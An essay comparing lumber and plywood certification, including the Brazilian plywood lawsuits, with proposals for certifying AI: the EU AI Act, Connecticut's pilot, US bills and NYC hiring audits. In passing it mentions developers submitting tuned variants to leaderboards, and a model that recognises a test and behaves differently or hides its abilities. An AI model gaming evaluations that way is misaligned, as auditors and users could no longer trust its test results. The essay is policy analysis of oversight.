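American building codes require structural plywood to have a stamp showing that it meets the PS 1 standard. In 2019, two American companies, PFS-TECO and Timber Products Inspection, were licensing that stamp to 36 mills in southern Brazil. That September, ten American plywood producers sued both companies and an accreditor, International Accreditation Service. LSU AgCenter's *U.S. plywood producers sue Brazilian certifying agencies* (2019) reports that the producers wanted $150 million and the withdrawal of the Brazilian certificates. They alleged that the region's pine grew so fast and contained so much weak juvenile wood that mills could not reliably make stiff enough panels from it.

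PFS-TECO had received complaints years earlier. *U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition v. PFS Corporation*, a March 2022 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida on whether the case should go to trial, quotes staff emails from 2013 and 2014 about panels that had warped or come apart. In a 2017 email, a PFS-TECO manager described 10 to 15 panels that the mill had picked as the best of two whole units. They were so badly glued that staff could pull the layers off by hand.

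The American producers belonged to APA, the association that Louisiana-Pacific was accused of deceiving, and some saw the imports as a threat to their business. APA began testing Brazilian panels in 2017 and published a warning in June 2018. Three more sets of tests followed.

| Tester | Date | Who arranged the tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA | 2017–2018 | The producers' trade association | 100% |
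| Timber Products Inspection | Autumn 2018 | One of the two certifiers | 100% |
| Clemson University | 2019 | The producers | 75% |
| Blackwater | 2021 | The producers | 50% |

The second row comes from the U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022), a court filing by the producers. If accurate, this result is the most telling, because Timber Products Inspection had no reason to want its own clients to fail. Blackwater's 50 percent means that five of ten sets of panels failed on average, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 5 percent of below-grade panels that PS 1 tolerates in a disputed shipment.

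PFS-TECO replied that its rivals had used the wrong test method and had examined panels from only some of its mills. It also argued that it had followed PS 1, which it read as letting mills choose their own samples and setting no minimum number of tests a year. One of its experts agreed that it had reasonably followed the rules for testing new products, but an expert for the producers thought its procedures lacked scientific integrity. PS 1 requires "adequate" sampling and testing without defining the word, whereas ALSC's regulations for lumber set a minimum number of inspections. A certifier could therefore do very little under PS 1 and still argue that it had complied. In June 2018 a PFS-TECO executive wrote that the company had "little to no data" from continuing tests of the Brazilian panels.

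The judge denied a motion to decide the case without a trial. In ruling on such a motion, a judge has to describe the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, here the producers. The order therefore establishes only that a jury could reasonably have found against PFS-TECO.

The case ended without a jury trial. Timber Products Inspection had already settled and agreed to end its Brazilian plywood programme by 31 August 2021. In May 2022 PFS-TECO consented to the district court's *Permanent Injunction & Entry of Stipulated Final Judgment* (2022), which gave it seven days to revoke its Brazilian certificates. PFS-TECO could not issue new ones until it had tested the region's trees and set up an inspection system that would keep the mills compliant. As part of the agreement, PFS-TECO waived any findings of fact.

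### A new certifier within weeks

The mills soon had another source of stamps when Forestwood Industries, a company based in New York, certified 17 mills. Insurance Journal's *After Federal Court Bans Brazilian Plywood Certifier, Another Appears* (2022) reports that this work began three weeks after the injunction. However, the producers said in their filing that they discovered the 17 certifications in mid-May, before the judge had signed the injunction.

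The producers asked the court to stop Forestwood and to make its accreditor, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), withdraw its approval. They alleged that Forestwood had relied on its predecessors' old tests. The laboratory linked to Forestwood had received accreditation only that March, for fewer than half of the tests PS 1 requires. Forestwood had certified more than 100 products, and the producers' expert calculated that each needed tests on 40 to 80 panels. That would have meant breaking or bending at least 4,000 panels in about two months.

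In June 2022, without waiting for a ruling, Miami-Dade County told its inspectors not to accept PS 1 stamps on the suspect Brazilian plywood as proof that it met the code, according to NAHB's *Brazilian Plywood Certifier Ordered to Revoke PS 1 Certificates and Grade Stamps* (2022). FEA's *ABIMCI States the Permanent Injunction Against PFS-TECO Does Not Cover Product Certified* reports the point made by ABIMCI, the Brazilian industry association, that the injunction did not restrict panels that mills had stamped by 31 May. A dealer could therefore lawfully sell such a panel even though an inspector in Miami would refuse it.

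Law360's *U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition v. Forestwood Industries, Inc* reports that a magistrate judge in the second lawsuit declined to restrain Forestwood in January 2023 and called the producers' accusations "mere speculation". A2LA settled on 2 September 2025, just before trial and more than seven years after APA's warning. The settlement does not establish that A2LA or Forestwood did anything wrong.

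### Would a single accreditor have helped?

In the 2022 injunction, the judge expressly found that plywood needed an oversight body similar to ALSC before its quality control could be as effective as lumber's. The injunction required PFS-TECO to urge the committee in charge of PS 1 to create one, with the power to visit mills unannounced and to check panels at ports, warehouses and shops. The finding has some weight because the judge had seen thousands of pages of evidence, but both sides had submitted the order together, so nobody was arguing the opposite.

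A single accreditor would probably have made a difference. A lumber agency that loses its accreditation cannot get another from a rival of the Board of Review, and a suspended mill cannot normally go straight to another agency. When two certifiers withdrew, the Brazilian mills faced no such delay and found a third, which had its own accreditor.

Timber Products Inspection, which is also a lumber agency, worked in both systems. If it inspected lumber strictly and plywood loosely, supervision would be a likely explanation. Nobody has published the figures needed for that comparison, and the company settled before a court could judge its work on plywood.

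Lumber and plywood also differ in ways unrelated to accreditors. An inspector can regrade a board by looking at its knots, but has to load a panel to find out how stiff it is. PS 1 lets the certifier decide how often to test. A single accreditor might have caught Louisiana-Pacific if it had arrived unannounced and picked its own panels, but if it had reviewed APA's test records, it would have seen excellent results for superboard. Supervising lumber graders likewise did not reveal the decline in southern pine.

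The most useful missing figure is the share of boards on sale that fall below their stamped grade. To find it, researchers would buy lumber at random and have independent graders regrade it. França and colleagues came close by testing shop-bought lumber, but they excluded any boards that the mills had stamped wrongly. A similar survey of panels would allow a fair comparison. Until somebody does both, the scarcity of lumber scandals could mean that false stamps are rare or that nobody has had a strong enough reason to pay for a search.

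### A special version of Llama 4

AI has had a public dispute about an unrepresentative sample. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement quoted a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models, which put Meta in second place. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released.

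Within days, users noticed that the version on LMArena wrote longer answers and used many more emojis than the one they had downloaded. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its policies. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

The resemblance to superboard is limited. Meta's announcement called the version experimental, LMArena does not certify anything, and no building's safety depended on the result. LMArena complained that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, which is a much less serious charge than mail fraud. But anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking was relying on a test of a different version.

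A developer can also get an unrepresentative score without building a special version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Suppose, for illustration, that 27 variants are equally good and that chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the variants' true score. A developer that published only that score would be doing what the Brazilian mill did when it sent the best panels from two units.

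The tested version of a model can differ from the one on sale for legitimate reasons. For example, evaluators measuring a model's dangerous abilities may ask for a copy without its safeguards, which makes a reassuring result harder to get. The certificate then has to state how the two versions differed and why.

Certifiers can choose their own samples to prevent dishonest sampling. They could test a model through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the developer which one, and compare the results with those from the official test. If the model's weights are downloadable, they could check that the released file matches the one tested. Neither precaution would help much if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

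### Who would notice

Competitors exposed the plywood problem because they were losing money and knew how to test a panel. AI developers have similar motives and can query one another's public models. Their evidence will be open to the objection PFS-TECO raised about APA, that a rival has every reason to find fault. Lost sales are also an unreliable sign of false certification. One American producer's Florida sales fell from $3.26 million in 2003 to about $353,000 in 2005 as Brazilian competition grew, more than a decade before APA's tests. An honest competitor with lower costs could just as well have caused that drop.

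Rivals will also miss anything they cannot see from outside or that does not affect their sales. A developer that lied to its auditor about how it protects its models from theft would not obviously take customers from its rivals. And if all the leading developers tuned special versions for the same test, none of them would gain much by complaining.

Employees are better placed to detect this kind of deception. The special panels at Olathe had a nickname and would hardly have been a secret to the workers who made them, yet the alleged scheme lasted about five years. PFS-TECO's staff discussed bad panels among themselves for at least as long. An AI company's engineers would know which version they had sent to the auditor, but those who reported a discrepancy would risk their jobs and perhaps valuable shares in the company. An auditor could make reporting easier by interviewing engineers without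 their managers present and by giving them a way to contact the accreditor directly.

Incident reports reach the certifier without anyone having to accuse an employer, but they are often ambiguous. PFS-TECO investigated a roof on which stamped Brazilian panels had warped. It attributed the warping mainly to the way the roof had been built, although one panel had three overlaps in its inner layer and did not comply with PS 1. Most weak panels never carry a load that would reveal the weakness, and the producers' witnesses could not name any customer who had been deceived by the stamps.

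An AI system's failures can be just as hard to attribute. If a customer service agent issues refunds it shouldn't, the fault may lie with the model, the company's instructions or a filter that somebody switched off. Failure reports become more informative when an accreditor collects them from many customers, because a fault that appears in 40 products is probably in the model they share. The reports will be of little use for checking a certificate about rare catastrophes, since the first report might be of the catastrophe itself.

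Courts were slow in all these cases, but they could force companies to hand over documents. The public knows about the hand-picked panels and the missing test data because the producers obtained PFS-TECO's emails in the lawsuit. Testers who bought panels at a lumber yard could never have found this evidence. But companies tend to settle, so after six years of litigation over Brazilian plywood, outsiders have plenty of evidence and almost no findings. An accreditor entitled to see the same emails could have acted on them in weeks.

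### Who pays for a false certificate

The Florida lawsuits produced two useful rulings about a certifier's responsibility, though both came before any trial. PFS-TECO and Timber Products Inspection argued that the stamps were the mills' statements, since the mills applied them, and that the stamps were opinions in any case. The district court rejected both arguments in *U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition v. PFS Corporation* (2021). It reasoned that the certifiers had authorised the stamps, which bore their names, and that whether a panel had met a standard was a matter of fact, unlike the airline safety ratings and business grades that other courts had treated as opinion.

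If an AI certificate states that a named version passed named tests within stated limits, somebody can prove it false. A certificate that calls a developer "responsible" or a model "trustworthy" is closer to a business grade, and its issuer would be more likely to avoid liability. Certifiers who worry about lawsuits may therefore prefer vague certificates, which are the least useful to customers.

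The judge also held that a careless certifier could owe a duty to people with whom it had no contract. The most obvious are people a weak building might injure, but the judge also included honest manufacturers who lose sales to cheaper, substandard products. On the same reasoning, an AI developer that paid for proper safety work might sue the auditor of a rival that had not, though other courts would be free to reject that reasoning.

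It is still unclear whether accreditors share this liability. International Accreditation Service and A2LA both settled, and ALSC publishes its own disclaimer. A disclaimer can bind those who accept it in a contract, but it is less certain to stop others from suing, since the judge let the producers' negligence claim proceed even though they had no contract with PFS-TECO.

Liability also deters only companies that have assets to lose. The producers estimated that a certifier earned about $18,000 a year from each Brazilian mill. At that rate, 36 mills would have paid the two certifiers about $1.3 million over two years. The producers' economist estimated that they lost $103.3 million in 2018 and 2019, roughly 80 times as much, though PFS-TECO's economist found no evidence that the imports had lowered prices. In the later case, the producers told the court that Forestwood and A2LA were too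 small to pay damages in the tens of millions.

An AI auditor would have the same problem on a larger scale. A firm that charged $500,000 for an audit could not pay for a failure that cost its client's customers $5 billion, so the threat of being sued for the full amount would deter it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would make more money available for claims. The developer is usually far richer than the auditor and knows which version it sent for testing. It would have to remain liable too, or it could escape responsibility by buying an audit.

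## Which laws would give an AI certificate force

If developers lose nothing by going without a certificate, those most likely to fail the tests can choose not to apply. Builders cannot ignore the grade stamp, because a building official can stop the work. The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that the law could put AI developers in a similar position.

### Four kinds of legal backing

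A law can make a certificate a condition of sale or use. The lumber stamp belongs mainly in this group, as a condition of use. A mill may sell unstamped boards, and people buy them for fences and sheds, but in most places a builder may not use them to hold up a house. The rule therefore applies only where a weak board could hurt somebody.

A law can instead presume that a certified product meets some other legal requirement. A manufacturer without a certificate can still prove compliance another way. Lumber grade stamps work partly like this. A building code requires a floor to carry a certain load, and an inspector who sees the right grade accepts the published design values without asking for a test.

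Some laws and bills offer certified companies protection in court. The strongest form bars certain claims entirely. A weaker form lets the company show the certificate to a jury, which may ignore it. The model building codes offer builders no such protection, although a builder sued over a sagging floor would surely cite the lumber's grade stamps in defense.

Governments can also refuse to buy anything uncertified. Federal departments were asking for grade-marked lumber two years before Los Angeles required it in its building code. A purchasing rule needs no new powers over private companies, so it is often the quickest of the four to introduce.

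### The European route

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they can be sold, and it uses a legal presumption to make the assessment easier. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documents, and make it possible for people to oversee the system. The system must also be accurate and secure to an "appropriate" level, a term that gives engineers little guidance.

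Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a system built to a listed standard meets the requirements that standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method must show that it is good enough.

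Article 43 determines who assesses a system. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, must be assessed by a notified body (a certifier approved by a national authority) unless the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product such as a medical device goes through the assessment the product already needs, which often involves a notified body.

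The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which is also used on European toys and kettles. The provider registers most systems for the listed uses in an EU database as well.

When FHA extended its grade-mark rule in 1959, it warned builders that a mill's own mark was not a grade stamp. By that test, the CE marking on a hiring system is equivalent to a mill's own mark. Sawmill employees also grade lumber, but an agency's inspector regrades a sample every month. In Europe, outside checks on AI systems are less regular and come after the sale. Each country's market surveillance authority may demand documents, test a system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be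 fined up to €60 million.

An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment, and a distributor must check for the CE marking before passing the system on. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Each of them can refuse a system without knowing how to test it, much as a building inspector can reject lumber by looking at its stamp.

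General-purpose models have their own rules, which don't require CE marking or approval before release. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Until harmonised standards exist, these providers can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

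### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. Changes made that year postponed them.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

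A main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. The standards bodies were due to finish them by April 2025, but the first public comment period, on a draft quality management standard, did not open until that October. The bodies then shortened their procedures, hoping to complete the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard still gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it.

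Los Angeles had an easier task in 1938 because mills had been stamping boards for over a decade, and the city only had to require the stamp. European lawmakers wrote the legal duty before the technical rules were ready. Their deadline gave companies a reason to send experts to the standards committees. But companies preparing hiring systems in early 2026 had to guess what an authority would consider accurate enough, and many asked for more time.

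The order in which the standards appear also affects how much the presumption covers. A quality management standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, describes how a company should run itself. If it appeared first, a company that followed it could have a presumption about its procedures before the limits on its system's error rate were settled.

### What Connecticut enacted

No American law requires frontier developers to hold a certificate from an outside body. The closest measure is a voluntary pilot in Connecticut, which Pluribus News's *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes as the first state system for third-party safety testing of AI products.

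Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which takes effect on 1 October 2027, allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, propose an acceptable level of risk for each, and explain how it will measure whether verified models stay within that level. It must also describe its staff's qualifications and its conflict-of-interest policy.

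Connecticut therefore asks the certifiers to write much of the standard. Two IVOs could use different limits when verifying models against the risk of self-harm, whereas every lumber agency that stamps a No. 2 joist applies approved limits on knots. The state can reject a lax proposal, but the department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations," so it may have few people able to recognize one.

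The main benefit to a developer is that it may use the certificate in court, within limits. If a user's family sues over an injury that they blame on a chatbot, and an IVO has verified the model against that kind of injury, the developer may offer the verification as evidence. It may not do so if the claim concerns a risk outside the IVO's approved scope. The verification is also inadmissible in an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption or defence there. The statute is evidently meant to deny the benefit to developers that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

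That is much less than immunity, because a jury that hears about the certificate may still decide that the developer was careless. An earlier Connecticut bill had a separate safe harbour programme, but the Senate removed it by amendment in April, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). The smaller reward gives lenient certifiers less to sell, but it may also attract few developers. Fathom calls Connecticut's framework voluntary, and a developer that stays out keeps its existing rights to sell in the state.

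The commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. For common harms, this could work as a check on the certifiers. Lawmakers will have little evidence of whether it does when they first review the pilot, because the evaluation is due by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after the law takes effect. The pilot ends in March 2031.

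Other states have done less. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs. Under California's SB 813, the state would have licensed private certifiers, and developers they approved would have gained protection in personal injury and property damage suits, but the bill failed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and say how they use outside evaluators. Before passing it, lawmakers dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits.

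### Promises and bills in Washington

At the federal level, outside audits of frontier developers depend on a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

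A signatory that found its auditor troublesome could leave the accord, just as some mills left the Southern Pine Association's 1925 marking campaign within a year because their customers disliked marked lumber. The White House has more influence over the signatories than a trade association had over sawmills, but it has set no legal penalty for leaving.

Congress has several stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three from late 2026, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

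Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles a building permit because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on IVOs to examine the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

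A fourth text came from a developer, Anthropic, which had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers when Politico published it in October 2026. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that frontier developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. But The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk.

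| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | By blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | By refusing approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking release |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | By proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

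Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The draft also lacks a licence, which is a serious gap. A building code that accepted any organisation's grade stamp would have let in the unaccredited "No. 2" lumber that turned up at a New York port in 2020. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough."

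These proposals have differed from the start on whether federal law should override state law. A draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have barred certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits under uniform national rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

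States could avoid part of this dispute by following the lumber model. States and cities adopt and amend their own building codes, but nearly all refer to PS 20, so a mill in Oregon can sell the same stamped joist in Indiana and Georgia. States could likewise keep their own AI laws and refer to one standard and one accreditor. Connecticut has taken a small step in that direction by requiring the evaluation of its pilot to recommend, where appropriate, legislation on reciprocity with other states.

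The bills may not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. A developer that released six models a year would release nine in that time, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt one almost immediately.

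The bills also differ on whether private certifiers should do the testing. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, supports the FRONTIER Act, arguing that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules but that competing verifiers who are accountable for results could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another framework for governing frontier AI, points out that a market of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. With only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent.

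The institute also warns that a rule against releasing untested models works only as well as the testing agency's capacity allows. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and each assessment takes eight weeks. The agency would need four or five teams working all year, even if the releases were evenly spaced. With only two teams, it would have to delay most of the models or let them be released untested.

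### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has something like a local code for AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with this law, though it might face a discrimination suit under other laws. The city also has no body that accredits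 the auditors.

Researchers have found few posted audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, roughly ten companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies used hiring software. The two percentages are not directly comparable because some of that software only stores applications and not every large company hires in New York.

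Employers with missing audits may still be complying with the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so, and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some say theirs does not. Many employers also lack the data on applicants' race and gender that the audit requires. Outsiders can't tell an employer with an exempt tool from one that is ignoring the law, and the title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty.

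In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of Local Law 144 by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The potential violations involved the quality of the companies' bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

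Those 32 companies were also the easy cases. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that outside researchers had already identified them as having published bias audits. The group did not include companies that used a covered tool and posted nothing, so the count of 17 is weak evidence of how common violations are in the city.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and applicants seldom had grounds to make one. Someone who receives a rejection email doesn't usually know that software ranked the applications, especially if the employer hasn't given the required notice. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department, and one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. The department also made little use of technical experts in another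 city office who could have helped it read the audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had the resources only for a complaint-driven system. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so a year with an unaudited tool could in theory cost an employer over $500,000. The main problem is that the city has no event like the framing inspection. A builder has to call the inspector before closing the walls, whereas an employer can start using a hiring tool without telling anyone. If employers had to register each tool with the city and state why it was or wasn't covered, the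 department would at least know which tools to check.

### Proposals for a building code

The idea of a building code for computer systems predates the current AI companies. Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, proposed one for software in *We Need a Building Code for Building Code* (2015). He wanted people in the industry to write rules that would exclude well-known kinds of flaw, for example through the use of programming languages that prevent certain memory errors. He and Tom Haigh also published such a code for the security of medical device software. Software that met Landwehr's code could still have other kinds of faults, just as a house that meets the building code may still be ugly or badly laid out.

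People have mostly used the comparison with building codes to argue for outside checking of AI. Neither Forum AI's essay nor Fathom's model bill provides the technical chapters that such a code would need. An AI building code in Landwehr's sense would start with failures that engineers know how to prevent. It might forbid an agent to make payments above a set limit without a person's approval, or require a company to keep records of which model version handled each request. An inspector could check whether a finished product follows such rules without predicting everything the model might do.

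Rules of this kind would do little about a model that hides its abilities during a test. They would also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than a list of benchmarks, because a payment limit makes sense whichever model requests the payment.

### Where an uncertified system could be stopped

Public purchasing is one of the simplest places to refuse an uncertified system, because the buyer can ask for the certificate before signing the contract. Connecticut's SB 5, as amended in April 2026, would generally prevent state agencies from acquiring an AI system that does not comply with state standards, and would require an impact assessment for each authorised purchase. Such a rule could also affect private sales, because an AI developer often sells the same model to everyone, whereas a sawmill can stamp only the boards that the government wants. A developer could avoid this effect by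 building a separate version for the government, and companies that don't sell to the government would be unaffected.

Insurers could refuse to cover businesses that use uncertified AI. A hospital would take that seriously because it can hardly operate without liability insurance. Its insurer could also specify which certificates it accepted, as the FHA did with grade marks. Insurers would have less influence over frontier developers. Some of these developers could pay for ordinary losses themselves, and unless the law required insurance, they could release a model without it.

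Most AI companies need computing power that cloud providers control. In many places the electricity company will not connect a new house until an inspector has passed the wiring. A law could likewise forbid cloud providers to run a large model commercially for a customer without a valid certificate. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models.

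A cloud provider could check a certificate against a public register in seconds, and could cut off a customer if the certifier later withdrew the certificate. But some of the biggest developers, including Google, run their own data centres and would in effect be checking themselves. Others rent from companies that have invested in them and would lose money by refusing to serve them. The provider also can't easily tell which model a customer is running without looking at material that the customer has good reason to keep private.

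Apple and Google already review apps before listing them in their stores, and could ask for a certificate number at the same time. This would suit products such as companion chatbots, which many people use on their phones. But the model usually runs on a remote server, so the developer can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. And if a store removes the app, users can often open the same service in a web browser.

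All these points of refusal depend on a company staying between the model and its users. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A website that hosts weights could refuse an uncertified model, as a lumber yard could refuse unstamped studs, but other sites might still host it. These models have to be checked before publication, because nobody can recall every copy afterwards.

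### Models used only inside the company

A sawmill owner who builds a house from the mill's own lumber still needs the inspector's approval, even though no lumber is sold, because the building code governs what holds up the house. Rules that depend on selling or releasing an AI model don't cover a developer's internal use of it. A developer could use a powerful model for months to write software or help design its successor without dealing with a customer, an app store or a public buyer.

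European law covers a company's internal use of AI only in part. The AI Act's high-risk rules extend to systems that a company builds for its own use, so a developer that used AI to rank its own job applicants would have to comply. Under Recital 97, however, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not need the state's approval before that use begins.

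Of the three congressional bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses the problem most directly. It would require evaluators to test models before both internal and external deployment. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

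Deciding when to inspect is harder. Engineers run unfinished models all day to train and debug them, and requiring approval for each run would stop the work. Building departments solved a similar problem by inspecting at several stages, usually including the foundation, the frame and the finished house. A regulator could require a permit for the largest training runs, then a check before staff outside the testing team could use the model, and another before the model could change the company's own code or start long tasks without supervision. The company's computers would record each event, and an evaluator working on site could compare those records with the list of approved models.
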